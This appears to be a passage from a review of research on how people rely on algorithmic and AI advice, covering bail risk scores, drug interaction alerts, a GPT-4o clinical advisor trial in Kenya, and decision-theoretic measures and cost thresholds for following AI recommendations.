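Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested a different score, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. It recommends either cash bail or release on a signature, without payment. The study randomized whether the judge saw the score in 1,891 first-arrest cases. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

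| | Judge without score | Judge with score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreed with the recommendation | 30% | 24% |
| Chose release when it recommended cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Chose cash bail when it recommended release | 15% | 11% |

Showing the judge the score reduced disagreements by only about a fifth and did not make the judge's decisions more accurate.

Random assignment solves the selective labels problem for this comparison. Suppose a judge decides 100 cases with the score and 100 without it, and 75 people in each group would behave well if released. If she releases 60 of those 75 with the score and 57 without it, she has set needless bail for 15 people in the first group and 18 in the second. Researchers can't observe how many people would behave well, but random assignment makes that number about the same in both groups, so they still know that the second group had three more cases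 of needless bail.

No cases in the trial followed the recommendation automatically, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done alone. Even so, they found that the recommendation did worse than the judge, mainly because following it would have led to more needless cash bail. Llama 3, a language model given the facts behind the score, did worse than the judge for the same reason.

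The Wisconsin trial and the study of 62 judges seem to contradict each other because they compared different things. In the trial, the score recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge working without it set cash bail in 25%. Since most people behave well when released, a stricter rule leads to more needless bail even if it ranks defendants by risk as well as the judge. In the study of 62 judges, Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by holding the release rate constant. The trial shows that the recommendations as issued were worse than the judge's decisions, but not that the score was worse at ranking risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues also had results for only about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial and present them as an illustration of their method.

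### When following advice protects the judge

A recommendation can affect judges for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendations changed what judges risked by making certain decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice may expect less blame if that person commits another crime.

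Elections can also affect how often judges follow an algorithm's advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges who faced re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed. Laboratory experiments would miss this kind of reliance because their participants don't face re-election.

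In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) concludes from the wider research on courts that algorithms have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Drug alerts that are usually wrong

Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as dangerous drug interactions. The alert appears after the doctor has chosen a drug, so every alert is a disagreement, and q is the share of alerts that are right.

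*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* is a study of drug interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors accepted 40% of the alerts. Reviewers then examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction.

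Doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode even more alerts, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. The software classed every one as "very severe". Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Two other hospital studies counted overrides without having reviewers judge them. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) used the records of a Saudi hospital. For *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018), researchers watched prescribers on three heart wards in England.

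| Setting | Alerts | Overridden | Later review of overrides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harvard-affiliated practices, 2009–2011 | 24,849 | 60% | 68% appropriate |
| Large teaching hospital, 2019–2021 | 38,409 | 88% | Pharmacist advised a change in 3% |
| Saudi hospital, 2020 | 7,098 | 92% | None |
| English heart wards | 199 | 69% | None |

A simple rule produces many false alarms because it uses so little information about the patient. At the teaching hospital, the software didn't use QTc, a measurement from a heart tracing that helps show whether certain drug combinations are dangerous for that patient. It also checked for overlapping prescriptions over too long a period. Half of all alerts concerned one pair of blood thinners, and a doctor switching a patient from one to the other could set off an alert without intending to give both together.

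The doctor has usually considered these details already. She has also avoided many of the combinations she recognises as dangerous, so those never reach the software. In most of the remaining cases, she has a reason for the prescription that the rule doesn't cover.

If only 3.2% of alerts are right, a doctor who overrides all of them is right 97% of the time. To be right as often as possible, she should accept an alert only if the case has a feature that is at least 30 times as common among right alerts as among wrong ones. Few doctors could find such a feature in the seconds they have, so ignoring nearly every alert may be the most accurate policy.

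However, accuracy weights an unnecessary change of drug and a fatal interaction equally, and the rare correct alert may matter a lot. Frequent false alarms also make people stop reading alerts, so they may dismiss even an obviously important one. The better remedy is to remove the alerts that are nearly always wrong, which raises q for the rest.

### What a log of overrides leaves out

The Harvard reviewers judged only overrides, so nobody knows how many of the accepted alerts were right. If the reviewed overrides were typical, about 19% of all alerts were right but overridden. Depending on how many accepted alerts were right, q, the share of all alerts that were right, could be anywhere from 19% to 59%. At the teaching hospital, the same calculation gives 3% to 15%, counting an alert as right only if a pharmacist would have recommended a change.

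This gap also hides over-reliance. If a doctor drops a suitable drug because of a false alarm, the log records an accepted alert and no reviewer looks at it. To find such cases, reviewers must judge both the alerts and the responses to them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) set out to do this in Saudi Arabia.

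Doctors recorded as overriding an alert may still have followed its advice. In the study by Alanazi and colleagues, the most common reasons doctors gave for overrides were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If they did, they followed the advice while keeping the patient on the drug. These are only stated reasons, however, and some doctors may have picked whichever one dismissed the alert.

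The log can also record an override as an accepted alert. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many doctors cancelled an order after an alert and then placed it again. The log showed the alert as accepted, but the study counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override.

### A language model's red alerts in Kenya

A language model can read the doctor's whole note instead of checking for a pair of drugs, so it should raise fewer false alarms. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested one in 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year medical diploma, to work with or without it.

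The advisor used GPT-4o, a much older model than those now available. It checked the record automatically as the clinician typed, and showed green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. Clinicians could ignore any alert. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of a nearly identical tool, describes a red alert that prompted a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

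A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the model's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. They also judged whether each clinician's response was justified. The breakdown below comes from matching the counts in the trial's flow diagram to its published totals.

| Clinician's response | Alerts | Response justified | Response not justified |
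| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

When clinicians rejected a red alert outright, the panel sided with the model 92% of the time. The Harvard reviewers sided with the prescriber in 68% of the overrides they examined. The two panels used different standards and the clinicians had different training, but the contrast is large enough to show that a high override rate means little without a measure of how often the advice is right.

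Under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance. The panel objected to 214 outright rejections of the advice but to only 15 cases in which the clinician followed it fully. The 487 cases of partial compliance are harder to classify, because a clinician who changed the drug but skipped a recommended test might have ignored the most important part of the advice or a minor one.

The 92% is only a rough estimate of q. A clinician's plan and the model's advice can both be acceptable. The panel also had to judge from written records, which may have left out good reasons a clinician had after examining the patient. Incomplete notes, rather than poor care, may have triggered some red alerts.

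Patients did not clearly benefit from the advisor. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the advisor and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the advisor, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The panel rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the advisor. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Two of them hold stock options in the company that runs the clinics.

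The trial compared clinicians with and without the advisor, so it can't show whether rejecting a particular red alert harmed the patient. Comparing patients whose clinicians followed the alerts with those whose clinicians didn't could mislead, because clinicians may follow alerts more readily when a patient looks seriously ill. A fairer test would hide a random share of the alerts, much as the Wisconsin trial withheld the risk score, but hiding a warning that a patient may be in danger is harder to justify.

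## Using the measured rates to compare the two errors

Counts of over-reliance and under-reliance show how often each error happened, but not whether people should have followed the AI more often, less often, or just as often in different cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024; not the team that ran the lung pathology trial) proposed a way to tell these possibilities apart. Their approach comes from statistical decision theory, which judges a choice by its expected result given what the person could know at the time.

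### How often people follow, and in which cases

The framework treats the person's first answer and the AI's answer as two recommendations, from which the person picks one. Reliance is the probability of picking the AI's answer when the two differ. This is the switching rate from the first section, which includes switches to the AI's answer whether or not that answer was correct.

Guo and colleagues then compare what people scored with three other scores:

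- The rational baseline is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer.
- The rational benchmark is the best expected score for someone who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the better bet every time.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best expected score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participants did, but in the most suitable cases.

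The gap between the second and third scores is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too much or too little. The gap between the third score and people's actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

In a hypothetical set of 100 decisive disagreements, 60 cases look routine, and the AI is right in 54 of them. The other 40 look unusual, and the AI is right in only 12.

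| What the person does | Times AI followed | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always keeps own answer | 0 | 34 |
| Always follows the AI (baseline) | 100 | 66 |
| Follows the AI in every routine case (benchmark) | 60 | 82 |
| Follows the AI in 50 routine cases (mis-reliant benchmark) | 50 | 74 |
| Follows the AI in 40 routine and 10 unusual cases | 50 | 62 |

The person in the bottom row gets 20 fewer right answers than the benchmark. Eight of those are reliance loss, because the person followed the AI 50 times instead of 60. The other 12 are discrimination loss. Telling this person to trust the AI more would address the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

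In this framework, access to an AI can't make a fully rational person worse off, because they could always ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches the same result in a mathematical model. In that model, the AI also helps a rational person less if they are more expert or if its information overlaps with what they already know.

### Sensible choices that turn out wrong

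Most studies, and the 2026 review by Raees and Papangelis, score reliance by whether the advice proved right. Guo and colleagues argue that this can mislead, because a good decision can have a bad result.

In the invented example, the ideal decision-maker follows the AI in all 60 routine cases and is wrong in six, which outcome scoring counts as over-reliance. She keeps her own answer in all 40 unusual cases, and the 12 where the AI was right count as under-reliance. Her RAIR and RSR are both 82%, although she couldn't have done better with the information she had. Chanda and colleagues write that well-calibrated reliance would drive both rates toward 100%, but this is possible only if the cases contain enough information to show who is right.

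Outcome scoring can also lead to contradictory conclusions about how much people should follow an AI. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI, they seem to have followed it too little. Yet in some of these experiments, researchers found that most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests they followed it too much. Both can be true if people followed the AI in the wrong cases.

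Outcome scoring treats all errors alike. Following the AI when it has a 51% chance of being right is a much smaller mistake, if it is one at all, than following it when it has a 5% chance. Guo and colleagues therefore measure the two losses by how much each lowers the expected score.

Their definition of over-reliance also has a weakness. They call reliance appropriate if its rate matches the ideal rate, which is 60% in the example. Someone who followed the AI in all 40 unusual cases and only 20 routine ones would match that rate but be right just 34 times. The rate is therefore informative only alongside the discrimination loss.

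Outcome-based counts are still the right measure of harm, since a patient with a wrong diagnosis is no better off if the doctor's decision was reasonable. The counts are misleading when researchers use them to judge the doctor's reasoning or decide what training she needs.

### Three experiments scored again

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to data from three earlier experiments. In the first, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan (2019) had people spot fake hotel reviews with several kinds of AI support. In every version, participants would have done better by always following the AI. The rational benchmark was only slightly higher than the score from that strategy, so even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers. The experiment was therefore a weak test of whether people and AI can do better together than either alone.

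Telling participants how accurate the AI was helped them more than showing them a heatmap of important words. Reliance loss was similar in both versions, but discrimination loss was lower when participants were told the AI's accuracy. This is hard to explain, because the accuracy figure is the same for every review and doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

The most informative result comes from the law-school admission questions used by Bansal and colleagues, who suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The new analysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Participants beat the rational baseline but achieved only a small part of the improvement that the benchmark showed was possible.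 Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

In the third experiment, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. One group saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the other made its own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that the group that predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first apparently brought people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them pick the right cases in which to rely on the AI. Results from the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues were somewhat more encouraging about people's ability to pick the right cases.

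The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain. To calculate the benchmark, researchers need to know how likely each answer was to be right in a given kind of case, which is hard to estimate for written texts because hardly any two are the same. The main analysis treated the observed outcome of each case as if an ideal decision-maker could have known it in advance. That sets the benchmark too high and makes people look worse at choosing cases than they were. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower benchmark, and reached the same conclusions. The finding that choosing the wrong cases was the main problem is therefore more secure than any estimate of the size of the loss.

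If that finding holds more widely, general messages about trusting AI more or less will achieve little, and people need help recognising where the AI fails. A follow-up, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), suggests measuring which facts about a case would improve people's decisions if they used them fully. An explanation could then point to facts that the AI's prediction already reflects but people tend to miss. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) extends this approach to information that the human's or the AI's decisions reveal and the other has not used.

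### A rule for unequal costs

People who can't tell good advice from bad still need a policy for disagreements, and the best policy depends on how large a loss each error causes. Let B be the loss when someone rejects correct advice, and C the loss when advice overturns a correct judgment. As before, q is the share of decisive disagreements in which the AI is right.

Someone who always keeps their own answer loses B whenever the AI was right, an average of qB per disagreement. Someone who always follows the AI loses C whenever the person was right, an average of (1 − q)C. Always following the AI is therefore better when

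C/B < q / (1 − q).

The right-hand side is the number of disagreements in which the AI was right divided by the number in which the person was right. The thresholds in this table were calculated from published counts. None of the studies reports them, and none measured B or C.

| Setting | AI right | Person right | Always follow the AI if C/B is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten pooled datasets | 21 per 100 cases | 13 per 100 cases | 1.6 |
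| Dermatologists using CORA | 171 | 48 | 3.6 |
| Singapore consultants reading mammograms | 174 | 145 | 1.2 |
| Most of seven radiologists, children with brittle bones | 10 | 76 | 0.13 |

For the dermatologists, always following CORA is better than never following it unless overturning a correct judgment is more than 3.6 times as bad as rejecting correct advice. For the children's X-rays, always following the AI is better than never following it only if overturning a correct judgment is less than about an eighth as bad as rejecting correct advice.

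The 0.13 figure applies only when at least five of the seven radiologists disagree with the AI. For a single radiologist, q is between 44% and 46%, based on the published averages from Pauling and colleagues, so the threshold is about 0.8. The Singapore figure is probably a little low, because it counts only disagreements that remained after the consultants had seen the AI's output.

B and C may be equal, because if the question has two answers, both errors leave the patient with the same kind of wrong diagnosis. An organisation may still set C higher because it feels responsible for harm its software introduced, or because a doctor who abandons a correct diagnosis is harder to defend in court. If it cares only about the number of wrong answers, C/B is 1, and following the AI is the better choice in the first three rows of the table.

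### When the direction of the disagreement matters

In breast screening, a missed cancer can be fatal, while a needless recall means more tests and some anxious weeks. The consultant can tell which error is at stake because she knows whether she or the AI reported cancer. The counts from Goh and colleagues make it possible to set a separate threshold for each case. The last column adjusts the counts to a screening programme in which 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, assuming the same error rates as in the study.

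| Disagreement | AI right | Consultant right | Threshold in the study | Threshold in screening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI reports cancer, consultant doesn't | 157 | 79 | 2.0 | 0.012 |
| Consultant reports cancer, AI doesn't | 17 | 66 | 0.26 | 43 |

In the top row, where only the AI suspects cancer, rejecting correct advice means missing a cancer, and following wrong advice means a needless recall. In the study, the consultant should follow the AI's warning unless a needless recall is more than twice as bad as a missed cancer, which hardly anyone would claim. In the bottom row, where only the consultant suspects cancer, the two errors have the opposite consequences. She should accept the AI's all-clear only if missing a cancer is at most about a quarter as bad as a needless recall. With this mix of patients, it is sensible to recall every woman whom either the consultant or the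 AI suspects of having cancer.

In screening, false alarms are far more common, and it is less clear whether to follow the AI or the consultant. Following every AI warning is worthwhile only if a missed cancer is at least 83 times as bad as a needless recall. Accepting every AI all-clear is worthwhile only if a missed cancer is less than 43 times as bad. If it is 60 times as bad, keeping the consultant's answer is better in both cases.

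The overall threshold of 1.2 combines two kinds of disagreement that call for opposite responses, so a single q can hide the difference between them. These numbers illustrate the problem and aren't advice for a real programme.

The same reasoning applies to drug alerts. At the hospital where pharmacists reviewed overrides, following the overridden alerts would have been better than overriding them only if ignoring a correct alert was at least 30 times as bad as changing a drug needlessly.

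### When more persuasive advice pays

Designers rarely choose between advice that people always follow and advice that they never follow. More often, they can present the advice more firmly, which makes people accept more of it. Suppose a new display raises the acceptance of correct advice by x and of wrong advice by y. It pays when

q · x · B > (1 − q) · y · C,

or, put differently, when C/B is below x/y times q/(1 − q). A display that raises both equally has the same threshold as always following the AI. A display that helps people tell good advice from bad raises x more than y, so it pays even at a higher C/B.

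The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* provides figures to try this on. Between the plainest display and the richest, the rate at which people followed correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, so x is 9.6 points. The rate at which they overrode wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, so y is 8.4 points. Without first answers, q is unknown. But the published rates cover all trials, including those where people would have agreed with the AI anyway, so the AI's accuracy of 75% can take the place of q:

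(0.75 × 9.6) / (0.25 × 8.4) = 7.2 / 2.1 ≈ 3.4.

For every 100 cars, the richer display led to about seven more right decisions when the AI was right and two fewer when it was wrong. The richer display is better overall unless being misled by wrong advice is more than 3.4 times as bad as failing to follow correct advice.

The researchers describe the same trade-off as a slope. For every point people gained in following correct advice, they lost 0.88 points in overriding wrong advice. With an AI that is right three times out of four, they could have lost 3 points before accuracy fell. Hardly any of this benefit comes from better judgment, since simply agreeing with the AI more often would have produced a slope of 1.

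The break-even ratio of 3.4 is also imprecise. The number of wrong suggestions that people overrode did not differ detectably among the four displays, and a rough calculation from the sample sizes suggests y could be anywhere from zero to 17 points. If y were 17, the break-even ratio would be 1.7. If y were zero, the richer display would be better regardless of how harmful each kind of error is.

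The second rule can also show when letting people choose case by case is better than a blanket policy. Compared with never following CORA, the dermatologists repaired 110 answers and spoiled 17. Compared with always following it, they kept 31 correct answers and missed 61 corrections. Their choices beat both blanket policies when C/B is between 61/31 and 110/17, or roughly 2.0 and 6.5. The table gives the total loss over their 219 disagreements at three cost ratios, with B set to 1.

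| Policy | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always follow CORA | 48 | 144 | 384 |
| Always keep own answer | 171 | 171 | 171 |
| What the doctors did | 78 | 112 | 197 |

If only accuracy matters, the doctors should have followed CORA every time. Their own choices were clearly best if overturning a correct judgment is three times as bad as rejecting correct advice. People in the pooled experiments of Berger and colleagues were worse at telling good advice from bad, so their own choices beat both always following and always ignoring the advice over a narrower range, when overturning a correct judgment is about 1.3 to 2.7 times as bad as rejecting correct advice.

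### How far the rules carry

Both rules depend on an average q, and a person often knows something that changes q in a particular case, such as how confident she is. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of hers. The threshold for following the AI is then 0.2 in cases where she is right 95% of the time, and 3.3 in cases where she is right 55% of the time.

But in the experiments where a language model argued for assigned answers, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who was wrong that often when she felt sure, and who always kept her own answer in those cases, would be using a threshold of 0.2 instead of the correct 3.3.

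The value of q also varied with whether the dermatologists thought a cited passage supported CORA's answer. When they thought it did, CORA was right in 121 disagreements and wrong in 23, a threshold of 5.3. When they saw no support, it was right in 50 and wrong in 25, a threshold of 2.0. If a doctor must use a single policy for all disagreements in each situation, and considers overturning a correct judgment three times as bad as rejecting correct advice, she should follow CORA in the first situation and keep her own answer in the second. Chanda and colleagues call their estimates of harmful reliance imprecise and observational, so the true thresholds could easily be closer together.

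Expertise changes both q and how people respond. Among the Singapore radiologists, who all used the same software, the threshold was 1.2 for consultants, 1.7 for senior residents and 2.0 for junior residents. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents recommended how to manage simulated breast cases. Advanced residents were right 90.7% of the time when the AI's estimate fitted the case and 89.3% when it didn't. The published totals imply that early-stage residents' accuracy fell from about 77% to 45%. A designer who measured x and y on beginners could therefore reject a display that would do experienced staff little harm.

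Acceptance rates from one interface may not hold for another, even if the advice is the same. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people predicted rearrest with advice from a panel of five AIs. They adopted correct advice 68% of the time when the panel was unanimous, but 35% or 22% of the time when it was divided. They also kept their own correct answers more often when the panel was divided. Similarly, Gor and colleagues' quiz teams switched 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer and 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed. Adding a second AI to a product therefore changes x and y, so anyone using these rules has to measure both rates again.

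The rules also treat each decision as separate, although a mistake can affect how people respond to later advice. Suppose that each time the AI overturns a correct judgment, the person later rejects one piece of correct advice. The loss from each such error is then C + B, and the break-even for the used-car display falls from 3.4 to 2.4. This effect may not occur if people never find out that the advice was wrong, as in the language-model experiments without feedback.

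Losing trust in the advisor can also help. Among students who received feedback, those who had seen the advisor fail were much less likely to give up a correct answer than those who had seen it succeed. So an early mistake can make later decisions better or worse, depending on how good the AI's later advice is. To measure this effect, researchers would have to follow the same people through months of work, record their first answers, and tell them which advice had been wrong.
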